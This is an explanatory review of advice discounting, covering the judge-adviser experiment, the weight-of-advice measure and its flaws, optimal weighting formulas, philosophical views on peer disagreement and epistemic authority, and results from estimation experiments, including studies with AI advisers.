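# Advice discounting: why clients ignore expert advice, and whether multimedia or interactive tools change that

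## What advice discounting is and how it is measured

Advice discounting means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to estimate a quantity, showing them someone else's estimate and recording how far they move towards it. On average people move less than halfway, even when the other person is as likely to be right as they are. Researchers call this egocentric discounting when people give the excess weight to their own opinion. The adviser can be a stranger, an expert or a computer program, and studies of AI advisers have multiplied since about 2020. Doctors, financial advisers and public agencies face the same problem in practice, and some have tried to solve it by delivering advice through tablets, videos, phone services or tools that let clients ask questions.

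An adviser recommends that a client who pays 5% of salary into a pension raise this to 8%, which is sound advice given what the adviser knows. A year later, the client is not paying 8%. The client may have given the advice too little weight and settled on 6%. The client may have accepted 8% and meant to fill in the form, but never did. Or the client may have had a good reason to refuse, such as a credit card debt at 20% interest that the adviser never asked about.

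Only the client who settles on 6% out of attachment to the old figure is discounting advice. A clearer explanation might help that client, but it would do little about the missing form, and a more persuasive presentation could lead the indebted client into a mistake. Suspicion of the adviser can also be a good reason not to follow advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of financial advisers who push whatever products pay them the highest bonus. Whoever designs the advice in that situation wants clients to accept it and has no interest in helping them tell good advice from bad.

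### The judge-adviser system

The standard experiment removes most of these complications. Researchers call it the judge-adviser system and usually trace it to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The judge is the person who makes the decision (the client, patient or user). The adviser, human or machine, only recommends. A trial runs like this:

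1. The judge answers a question alone. This is the first estimate.
2. The judge sees the adviser's estimate.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran a typical experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven undergraduates each estimated the distance by air between sixty pairs of European capitals, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after receiving advice. They believed the advice came from someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier round, but a program generated it by shifting each student's first estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%. This let the researchers control exactly how far the advice was from that estimate.

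Most of what researchers know about discounting comes from settings like this one. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 and found that 82% used laboratory experiments. It describes a usual laboratory study in which the judge and adviser are anonymous strangers, the judge receives unrequested advice and decides within minutes, and accuracy earns a small payment at the end. The judge normally cannot ask the adviser anything.

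Researchers need the judge's first estimate to tell whether a judge who ends up agreeing with the adviser was influenced or already had the same idea. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that once researchers know what the person would have predicted alone, they can calculate how well an ideal combination of person and adviser would have done and compare the actual decisions with that.

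Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also has a drawback. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real decisions people don't form an independent answer before getting advice, and that those who make a first guess may anchor on it. If so, the procedure may cause some of the discounting it measures.

### Weight of advice

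The usual score for a trial is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge travels. Schultze and colleagues credit the formula to Harvey and Fischer, who used it in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the first estimate is 200, the advice is 300 and the final estimate is 230. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 units between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.3. The final estimate is therefore a blend of 30% advice and 70% first estimate (0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 200 = 230). A weight of 0 means that the judge did not move, 0.5 means that the final estimate is halfway between the two, and 1 means that the judge adopted the advice. Because the units cancel, researchers can compare weights across estimates of kilometres, calories or pension contributions. The client who was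 advised to pay 8% and went from 5% to 6% gave that advice a weight of one third.

Average weights in laboratory studies are roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but they mostly come from a mix of different responses rather than from judges who move about a third of the way each time. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) reanalysed three sets of data and found the same three clusters in each. Judges often ignore the advice completely, sometimes adopt it completely, and otherwise land somewhere in between. If five out of ten judges ignore the advice, two adopt it and three move halfway, the mean weight is 0.35, although none of them moves 35% of the way.

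A video might raise the average weight people give to advice by getting fewer people to dismiss the advice outright, or by getting those who compromise to move a little further towards it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the two steps separately, first the chance that a judge declines, adopts or compromises, and then the size of the compromise.

### Where the ratio breaks down

The weight can be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the formula divides by the distance between them. Suppose the first estimate is 295, the advice is 300 and the final estimate is 310. The judge has moved 15 units and the advice was only 5 units away, so the weight is 15/5 = 3. If the advice had been 100 units away, the same move would have given a weight of 0.15. The advice probably prompted a second thought, or the judge preferred a different round number, rather than trusting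 the adviser three times over. If the judge had gone down to 290 instead, the weight would have been −1. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, estimate that perhaps less than 5% of scores fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Even a few such scores can distort an average. Nine trials at 0.3 and one at 3 average 0.57, which suggests a judge who favours the adviser. Researchers commonly either truncate these scores, as Schultze and colleagues did, or exclude them. Truncation sets scores above 1 to 1 and scores below 0 to 0, which lowers the average in the example to 0.37. Exclusion lowers it to 0.3. However, truncation records the judge who went to 310 as having adopted the advice, and exclusion drops people who moved away from the advice, who are arguably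 the clearest resisters in the sample.

Advice close to the judge's own estimate causes a subtler problem, which truncation does not fix. When the advice was closest to their first estimate, students in the capitals experiment kept that estimate about 80% of the time, which gives a weight of 0. Yet their confidence rose most in those trials, so they had used the advice as confirmation. Only the confidence ratings distinguish these judges from those who dismissed the advice, since both receive a weight of 0.

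Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose replacing the ratio with a regression that predicts final judgments from first estimates and advice across all trials. The coefficients can differ from person to person, and the coefficient on advice serves as the weight. Because the method never divides by the distance between first estimate and advice on a single trial, a trial where the two are very close cannot inflate the result. Most of the existing evidence uses the ratio, though, so those findings are subject to its quirks.

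### Yes-or-no choices

When a question has only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", a judge cannot move part of the way toward the advice, so experiments keep the same three steps but count how often judges change their answers. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then chose again. They rated their confidence both times. Without those ratings, someone who went from near certainty to serious doubt but kept the same answer would seem not to have responded to the advice.

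Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review the scores in use, including the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share that people change after seeing it. The two can differ widely. Suppose a judge already agrees with the adviser on 70 of 100 cases and switches to the adviser's view on 12 of the other 30. Agreement is 82%, which suggests deference, but the judge switched in only 12% of all cases, which suggests stubbornness. The judge switched in 40% of the 30 disagreements, and this figure is conceptually closest to the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly objects that treating reliance as plain acceptance or rejection of an AI system's output lumps together people who relied on the system and people who simply agreed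 with it.

### From weight to uptake

The weight of advice and the rate of switching both measure a judgment made moments after the advice is given. Advisers usually care about uptake, meaning whether the client makes the transfer, takes the tablets or plants the seed. A client who accepts the advice may still not form an intention to act on it, or may form one and not carry it out. The pension client who agreed to 8% but never sent the form gave the advice a weight of 1 and fully intended to follow it, but is recorded as having refused.

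Uptake alone doesn't show whether advice changed a client's decision, because field records seldom include the client's first estimate. A client who had already decided to pay 8% before an adviser recommended it is still recorded as following the advice. To find out what the advice changed, researchers need a comparison group that did not get it, or got it in another form.

Attitudes are a poor substitute for either measure. Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, whereas reliance is a behaviour, and Schemmer and colleagues note that each can occur without the other. A client may follow a distrusted bank adviser's advice because it seems the best option available, or reject a recommendation that seems wrong despite trusting the adviser in general. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system when they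 should. A trial showing that clients liked, trusted and remembered a video therefore does not show that they acted differently.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Uptake alone is not the goal either, since some advice is wrong. Crossing what the judge does with whether the advice was right gives four cells:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
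| Judge rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance (on oneself) |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. How often someone follows advice is a poor measure of this. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a case with ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person who follows seven of them. If the person follows the seven right ones, every decision is correct. If they follow all three wrong ones and only four right ones, accuracy falls to 40%. A person who cannot tell right from wrong recommendations, and follows 70% of each kind, can expect 58% accuracy. That is worse than the 70% they would get by following every recommendation, even though they follow advice exactly as often as it is right.

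Researchers fill in the table differently when the advice repeats the judge's first answer. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a judge who starts out wrong, hears the same wrong answer from the adviser and stays wrong has over-relied. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases where the advice matches the first answer, because nobody can tell objectively whether a judge who keeps that answer relied on the adviser or on their own judgment. They compute two rates from the remaining cases: how often people who start out wrong take up correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer despite incorrect advice. A judge who always gives in scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, ten use the traditional count and ten use the pair of rates, so "over-reliance" may mean different things in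 different studies.

The table also works only for questions with a right answer. For graded tasks, where answers can be better or worse, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead checks whether following the advice would have improved on the person's first answer. This covers many more tasks, but it does not help much with personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026).

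### When a low weight is no mistake

The formula for the weight of advice does not include the true answer. The judge who moved from 200 to 230 on advice of 300 scores 0.3 whether the adviser is a specialist or a random passer-by, although 0.3 may be too much weight to give a passer-by. A judge may also have information that the adviser lacks, as the client with the credit card debt did.

Several experiments found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their own opinion. This can look closed-minded, but Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice*, show that a rational judge could do the same if unsure how competent the adviser is. Advice very far from a reasonable first estimate is some evidence that the adviser is not very competent. A researcher therefore has to know something about how accurate the judge and the adviser each are before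 calling a weight of 0.3 discounting. For two equally accurate people whose errors are independent, the usual benchmark is 0.5.

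## Theory: how much weight advice deserves

Two equally accurate people should average their estimates because their errors partly cancel. Suppose two cities are 200 km apart, the judge guesses 180 and the adviser guesses 240. The judge is out by 20 and the adviser by 40, but their average, 210, is out by only 10. If the judge had guessed 220, both guesses would have been too high and the average, 230, would have been out by 30, the same error as picking one of the two guesses at random would give on average.

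Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call the first case bracketing, because the guesses fall on either side of the truth. When that happens, the average of the guesses is more accurate than the average judge. In their experiments, people often thought it was only as accurate. In the second case, the judge would have done better to ignore the advice, but a judge who does not know which guess is closer cannot identify those cases in advance.

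### Deriving the best weight

Averaging opinions is right when the people giving them are equally expert. Otherwise, a formula from economic forecasting gives the weight each opinion deserves. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits Reid and, separately, Bates and Granger with the first general models for combining forecasts optimally, in the late 1960s.

The formula needs three numbers. The first two, s1 and s2, are the spreads, or standard deviations, of the judge's and the adviser's errors. For someone whose errors average zero, the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared error, and it is a fair measure of how far off that person typically is. The third, r, is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 when the errors are independent and approaches 1 when the two people tend to err in the same direction.

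If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate contains a share (1 − w) of the judge's error and a share w of the adviser's. The expected squared error is therefore:

(1 − w)²·s1² + w²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2

To find the lowest point of this curve, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero:

−2(1 − w)·s1² + 2w·s2² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s1·s2 = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight:

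w = (s1² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

*Combination of Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, works through the same proof and points out that when s1 and s2 are equal, the top of the fraction is half the bottom, whatever the correlation. Equally accurate people should therefore average their estimates even if they share many of their errors.

With independent errors, the formula simplifies to w = s1² / (s1² + s2²), which depends only on the ratio of the two spreads. An adviser whose typical error is half the judge's deserves a weight of 0.8, and one whose typical error is twice the judge's still deserves 0.2. So even fairly poor advice is useful, provided that it is honest and the judge doesn't give it too much weight. A weight of 0.3 would be correct for an adviser whose typical error is about one and a half times the judge's.

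### What discounting costs

If a judge and an adviser each have a typical error of 20, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is 0.5. The expected squared error is then 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 400 = 200, so the judge's typical error falls from 20 to 14.1. At 0.3, a typical weight in experiments, the expected squared error is 0.49 × 400 + 0.09 × 400 = 232, and the typical error is 15.2. That is about one unit more than at the best weight, so the judge still gets most of the benefit.

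If the adviser is instead an expert whose typical error is 10, half the judge's own, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, which reduces the judge's typical error to 8.9. A judge who gives the advice a weight of only 0.3 has a typical error of 14.3, which is better than 20 without advice but slightly worse than averaging with a peer.

The extra squared error from using the wrong weight is the square of its distance from the best weight, multiplied by the denominator in the formula. With the peer, a weight of 0.3 is 0.2 away from the best weight, so the penalty is 0.04 × 800 = 32. With the expert, it is 0.5 away, so the penalty is 0.25 × 500 = 125. Because the distance is squared, small departures from the best weight add very little error, but the error grows quickly as the departure gets larger.

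Discounting is more worth fixing when the advice comes from an expert than when it comes from a peer. Most laboratory studies pair judges with advisers like themselves, where discounting does the least damage. A client who gives a competent pension adviser's advice the same weight of 0.3 is making a much larger mistake.

### Errors that judge and adviser share

The client's and adviser's errors are often correlated. For example, a client may base a first estimate on a newspaper article that the adviser has also read. The table shows how the two worked cases change when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5.

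| Adviser's typical error | Correlation | Best weight | Error at best weight | Error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (peer) | 0 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| 20 (peer) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| 10 (expert) | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| 10 (expert) | 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 15.7 |

With a peer, the best weight stays at 0.5, but the advice improves accuracy less because averaging cancels less error, so discounting it loses almost no accuracy. *Combination of Forecasts* concludes that a forecaster choosing between two equally accurate sources should prefer the one whose errors correlate less with those of the existing forecast.

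With the expert, the best weight rises to 1. The judge's own estimate no longer adds anything useful to the expert's, so the judge should simply adopt the advice. At still higher correlations, the formula gives weights above 1. If r were 0.8, a judge who guessed 200 and heard 250 from the expert should answer 267. The answer lies beyond the expert's estimate because, under these assumptions, both people err in the same direction and the judge errs further. Hardly anyone could know the correlation well enough to use such a weight.

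The formula also assumes that neither person's estimates are consistently too high or too low. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, describes an estimate as the truth plus a constant bias plus random error, and averaging reliably removes only the random error. Suppose the expert with a typical error of 10 also earns commission and recommends figures that are 20 too high on average. The expert's average squared error is now 100 + 400 = 500, and the best weight for the advice falls from 0.8 to 0.44. A client who knows the size of the bias can do better by subtracting 20 from the recommendation and then giving it a weight of 0.8 as before. If the client knows only that the expert has an incentive to mislead, they don't know how much to subtract.

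### When the judge has to guess who is better

A professional forecaster can estimate the best weight to give advice from a long record of past forecasts. Someone choosing a pension once has no such record, so they have to guess how much better the adviser is. Errors in this guess could make careful weighting worse than a crude rule.

*Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* compares weighting with two crude rules, always averaging and always picking whichever estimate seems better. Averaging works best when the two people are close in ability or the difference is hard to see. Otherwise, weighting works well. If the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the adviser's, weighting still does better than averaging when the judge misjudges the difference in ability by 50% in either direction.

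Picking one estimate and discarding the other does badly when the judge picks the wrong one, but it can work well when the gap in ability is large. Using only the more accurate person's estimate beats averaging when the other person's average squared error is more than three times as large. In the worked example it is four times as large, so adopting the expert's figure outright (typical error 10) beats averaging (11.2), as well as any weight on the advice below 0.6. A client who knows that they tend to cling to their own opinion might therefore do better adopting an expert's recommendation in full than trying to weigh it.

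### The case that discounting is reasonable

All these calculations take the adviser's honesty and accuracy as known. People rarely know either, and Jaquiery (2021) argues in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* that discounting is a sensible habit when they don't. The argument rests on simulations of evolution in populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 decisions in its lifetime, blending its own estimate with another agent's advice using a fixed weight inherited from its parent. Agents with smaller errors tended to leave more offspring, and 1% of offspring received a slightly altered weight. Agents could not learn which advisers were good.

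Judges and advisers were equally able on average, so the best weight was 0.5 when nothing interfered with the advice. Jaquiery then introduced three problems, one at a time. In the first, advisers occasionally gave an extreme answer in the wrong direction. When they did this between 0.6% and 0.9% of the time, the average weight on advice ended up at 0.2 to 0.3, which is about what experiments find in people. At those rates, between 58% and 70% of agents would never receive bad advice. Their caution would look pointless to an observer, although the same caution protected the agents who did receive bad advice.

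In the second simulation, advisers were honest but careless, and their errors only had to be spread about 30% wider than the judge's to produce the same low weights. Discounting also evolved in the third simulation, without malice or carelessness. Agents had to say whether a value was above or below 50 and how sure they were. About half of them exaggerated their confidence, and every agent interpreted advice as though the adviser used the same confidence scale it did. Similarly, a doctor might say "very likely" and mean 70%, while the patient takes it to mean 95%.

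The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The formula gives a weight of 0.37 to an adviser with 30% wider errors, and about 0.47 to one whose error is four times the usual size in one answer out of a hundred. The simulated agents gave advice much less weight than either figure. Jaquiery also acknowledges that the agents could not notice when advice was implausible. People do notice, so misleading advice that seems plausible would have to be more common to justify the same caution.

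People also adjust their caution to the adviser, which the simulated agents could not do. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery asked participants to place events on a timeline with help from two advisers. A program generated both advisers' answers in the same way, but participants heard that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. They rated each piece of advice for honesty before answering. Even when they rated the advice as honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the adviser described as trustworthy (0.67) than if it came from the other (0.48). In a second experiment, which used groups of advisers, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44. The samples were small, with 17 and 46 participants after exclusions.

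Other experiments support this. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) tested more than 1,100 Americans on financial, property and medical scenarios. Participants discounted advice when a selfish speaker stood to gain from misleading them, but discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent. When speaker and listener shared the payoff, a larger incentive made participants trust the speaker more, so they were not simply distrusting anyone with money at stake. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, had pairs of people answer the same questions under different payment rules. When the pair were competing, the first player's advice was least honest and the second player gave it the least weight.

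### Testing the case with honest advisers

Jaquiery's own data cast some doubt on suspicion as the whole explanation for discounting. If it were, discounting should disappear once the judge knows that the adviser is honest and accurate. In the first timeline experiment, participants' initial answers were off by an average of 19 years and the advice by 8. If we treat these averages as spreads and assume the errors are independent, the best weight for the advice is about 0.85, well above the 0.67 that participants gave to honest-looking advice from the honest adviser. However, they did not know exactly how accurate that adviser was, so some of the shortfall may have been reasonable doubt.

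Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed that doubt in *Not Learning from Others*. Their participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. Each participant drew some balls and returned them, and a partner did the same from that urn. A red ball is equally informative whoever draws it, so partners did not differ in skill. In the first experiment, with 500 people in Chennai, partners talked face to face and split the payment for accuracy equally, so they had good reason to tell the truth. Participants' guesses still responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

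Poor communication between partners could have explained that, so in another condition the experimenter told each participant exactly what the partner had drawn. The gap grew to 87%. In a second experiment, participants sat next to their partner and watched the balls come out of the urn, and they still responded 41% less to those draws than to their own. In an online version with 4,489 British and American participants, the gap was much smaller, at 17%. Doubling the stakes did not reduce it. Most of the online participants (77%) said they treated both sets of draws alike, but even they responded 15% less to their partner's.

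These percentages can be roughly converted to weights of advice. If people treated their own and their partner's draws equally, the partner's draws would account for half of the total response. With a 54% gap, their share is 0.32, and with a 17% gap, it is 0.45. The face-to-face figure is close to the weight people give advice in ordinary estimation experiments, even though none of the usual reasons for caution were present.

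Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found a similar inconsistency with judgments instead of coloured balls. Participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other person's. They had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both situations. If people know how accurate two sources are, they have no statistical reason to change the weights because one of the sources is themselves.

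Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed five kinds of experiment and found 45 studies in which people underused information from others and four in which they overused it. They doubt that a defence against manipulation can explain the pattern, because in most of these studies participants only see what someone else answered, and nobody is trying to persuade them. Participants also seem to trust answers more when the people giving them know that others will see them. Morin and colleagues also consider the argument that discounting is rational for anyone who believes they are more reliable than a random stranger. The argument is valid, but it doesn't explain why so many people would believe this about topics in which they have no particular expertise.

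Jaquiery's account can accommodate much of this evidence because it concerns expectations that people bring into the laboratory from elsewhere. A habit of caution about advice could be useful over a lifetime and still be a mistake in an urn experiment. A client who applies the same habit to an adviser with no conflict of interest and an excellent record also loses accuracy, and assurances of the adviser's honesty will probably recover only part of that accuracy.

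### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about disagreements in belief between epistemic peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) gives the example of two friends who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Both have good records at this sort of arithmetic, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

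In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, which holds that my confidence in being right should match what I would have expected beforehand, had someone described the circumstances of the disagreement to me but not the reasoning that led me to my answer. Suppose instead that I may favour my own answer each time we disagree, simply because it is mine. After a hundred disagreements, Elga argues, I would conclude that I had been right in most of them and was therefore the better judge, without having checked any of the answers.

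Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose the evidence makes a claim only 20% likely, but two peers misread it, one saying 70% and the other 90%. Splitting the difference gives 80%, and it would be odd if two bad readings made that a reasonable belief. On Kelly's total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Someone who reasoned well may then move less than someone who reasoned badly. The equal weight theorist replies that both feel they reasoned well, and that their disagreement puts this in doubt.

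The optimal-weight formula is closer to Elga's view. It uses s1 and s2, which describe how the two people perform over many questions, and has no term for who reasoned better on a particular question. But it applies to estimates of quantities, and equal weight is harder to define for probabilities. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, show that the most obvious ways to define it precisely conflict with Bayesian principles, the standard rules for updating probabilities. They also find versions that avoid the conflict, but don't claim these are attractive.

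A medical case shows why averaging can fail. Two doctors each start out giving a diagnosis a 50% chance. They run different, independent tests, and each arrives at 80%. The average is 80%, but a patient who hears from both should be more confident than either doctor. Each test favours the diagnosis by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging treats the second result as a repeat of the first. It makes more sense when both people worked from the same information, as with the restaurant bill.

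Both views extend to experts, which matters because few clients are their adviser's peer. Elga's view implies that a client who would have expected the adviser to be right in nine out of ten disagreements should be 90% confident that the adviser is right in this one. Elga also allows for a client who knows something the expert doesn't. The client with the credit card debt, for example, should defer to what the adviser would recommend after hearing about the debt. The obvious way to find out is to ask, which a client can't do with a leaflet.

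Kelly's view and the equal weight view give expert advice much the same weight when the client cannot follow the technical evidence, because the expert's opinion is then most of the evidence the client has. If a client works through the adviser's argument and finds a real flaw, Kelly's view lets the client stay more confident in their own opinion than the equal weight view does. This difference is of little help to clients who cannot tell a real flaw from their own misunderstanding.

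### Should an expert's verdict replace the client's own reasons?

A more radical proposal is that the client should not weigh the advice at all. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that when someone has good grounds to think that believing an authority will serve them better than working the question out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons rather than being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski adapts it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, in which an authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on.

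In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren defends preemption with an account of trust. He argues that trusting someone partly means no longer taking precautions against being let down. On this account, a patient who hears a diagnosis and then goes through all the symptoms again to check it has used the doctor as a source of evidence but has not really trusted the doctor.

The optimal-weight formula conflicts with preemption whenever the errors are independent. In the worked example, the best weight for the expert was 0.8, because the client's own guess still carried some information. Ignoring that guess raises the typical error from 8.9 to 10, but a client who tries to weigh both estimates and gives the expert only 0.3 has a typical error of 14.3. Preemption is slightly less accurate than perfect weighting, and it can be much more accurate than the weighting people actually do.

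Jennifer Lackey thinks it is dangerous for people to let an expert's word replace their own reasons. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), and in later work on what she calls predatory experts, she argues that followers who do this have no way to recognise when a leader tells them something outrageous. She would have experts act as advisers, like expert witnesses in court, who offer and explain evidence while the layperson remains responsible for the verdict. Zagzebski can answer that followers need good grounds for treating someone as an authority, and that an outrageous claim may destroy those grounds. But this answer requires followers to use their own view of the subject, at least in extreme cases.

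On Zagzebski's and Keren's view, the pension client should judge the adviser rather than the recommendation. The client may know nothing about investment returns but can still find out whether the adviser has a licence, earns commission or has a history of complaints, and whether other advisers would say the same. If the adviser passes these checks, the client should pay the 8%. On Lackey's view, the client should also ask why 8% is the right figure and check the answer against what they know. This gives some protection against a bad adviser who has passed the checks, but it also lets the client reject good advice for poor reasons.

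How much advice discounting matters depends on which recommendations the client overrules. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the client overrules a fifth of the recommendations. If the adviser was right in 80% of the overruled cases, the client's accuracy drops from 90% to 78%. Overruling helps only if the adviser is wrong in more than half of those cases. Clients probably meet that standard if they refuse only when told to transfer their savings into the adviser's personal account, but probably not if they refuse whenever the recommended contribution feels a bit high.

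## Estimation experiments: how far people discount advice from humans and machines

The most often quoted figure is that people move 20% to 30% of the way towards the advice. It comes from a few small experiments published between 1997 and 2009. The average across many more studies is nearer 40%, and people who receive estimates from AI systems seem to move about as far. Nearly all of these averages come from people guessing numbers at a computer.

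### The founding experiments

In 1997, Harvey and Fischer asked people in Britain to judge the severity of disease outbreaks from several clues, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them answer again. By Yaniv's account, participants moved their estimates about 20% to 30% of the way towards the adviser's. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reported four studies in which people estimated dates from Middle Eastern history. Three measured how much weight people gave advice, and the fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

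Yaniv's 2004 paper gives the most detail. Thirty students in Israel estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, along with their own answer and one picked at random from fifty answers by earlier students. They earned a shekel, about 30 cents, for each final answer with a smaller than average error. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Their accuracy didn't justify this, since their first answers were off by about 56 years on average and the advisers' by about 50.

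The students had some idea of how much they knew. The less accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.33, and the more accurate half gave it 0.20.

Soll and Larrick (2009) studied how people combine two estimates in tasks such as predicting the average salaries of graduates from American business schools. People mostly either chose one estimate or averaged the two, and averaging was more effective.

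### How much accuracy the advice added

Even heavily discounted advice helped Yaniv's students, reducing their average error by about a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv then used the true answers to calculate the best weight to give the advice on each question. It averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave. If they had added 0.17 to their weight on every question, their error would have fallen to about 43 years. As the theory predicts, discounting a peer's advice did little harm to accuracy, and the difference of about two years is too small to distinguish from chance with 30 people.

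The gain depends on the advice containing real information. In another of Yaniv's experiments, with 76 students, a computer produced the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years from the student's own answer, so half of it pointed away from the truth. Average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4. Many later experiments, including the one on European capitals, generate advice in a similar way, so they can measure how far people shift their answers toward advice but not how much real advice would have helped.

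Advice can also improve people's later estimates, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. In Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, people who received advice on some questions became more accurate in their first answers to later ones, particularly when the advice was good. Someone who keeps guessing lower than the adviser may start to guess higher on later questions, even if they gave the earlier advice a weight of zero.

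### A task where the right weight is known

With historical dates, researchers can only estimate the best weight for advice afterwards. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) introduces a task in which the best weight is known in advance. Participants estimated a city's annual rainfall from the readings of several weather stations. A simulated adviser had equally precise readings from other stations, and participants knew how many. The best weight for the advice is the adviser's share of all the readings. If both have three readings, it is 0.5, and if the adviser has six and the participant three, it is 0.67.

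In the first study, 83 German students made estimates for 72 cities, with the student and the adviser each having between zero and five readings. When both had equally many, the students gave the advice a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.5. When the students had no readings and could only guess, they gave it 0.89 instead of 1. When the adviser had none, and the students knew that the advice was a random number, they still gave it 0.08. Attachment to one's own opinion can't explain that last result, and some people seem to move a little towards any number they see.

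The second study compared 149 German students with 142 Chinese students, with advice based on three or six readings. The best weight to give the advice averaged 0.5 across the trials. The Chinese students gave it 0.44 and the Germans 0.37, mainly because the Chinese students more often averaged the advice with their own estimate and less often ignored it. Doubling the adviser's readings from three to six should have raised the weight by 0.17, but it rose by only about 0.05 among the Chinese students and 0.09 among the Germans, roughly a third to a half as much as it should have.

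### Pooling the experiments

Bailey and colleagues combined the results of experiments like these in a 2023 meta-analysis. They searched four databases in February 2020 and asked researchers for unpublished data. They included studies in English that used the judge-adviser procedure, calculated the weight of advice with the usual formula or a variant, and provided enough statistics to pool. They left out decisions by pairs and groups. This gave them 346 average weights from 129 separate samples in 53 articles, with 17,296 participants.

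Bailey and colleagues' pooled weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. That interval is for the overall average, and individual experiments varied far more. The true average in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.71, based on the variation they report within and between studies. Most of the variation reflected real differences between experiments, and almost none came from small samples. The best predictor they found was how the experimenters had described the adviser.

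| Description of the adviser | Samples | Pooled weight | Weight after correcting for missing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, such as an expert | 45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Neutral, such as another participant | 90 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Low quality, such as a novice | 24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The last column corrects for publication bias by estimating how many studies with low weights went unpublished, adding them back and recalculating the average. A separate test found publication bias in the data as a whole but not within any of the three groups, so the corrected figures may be too low.

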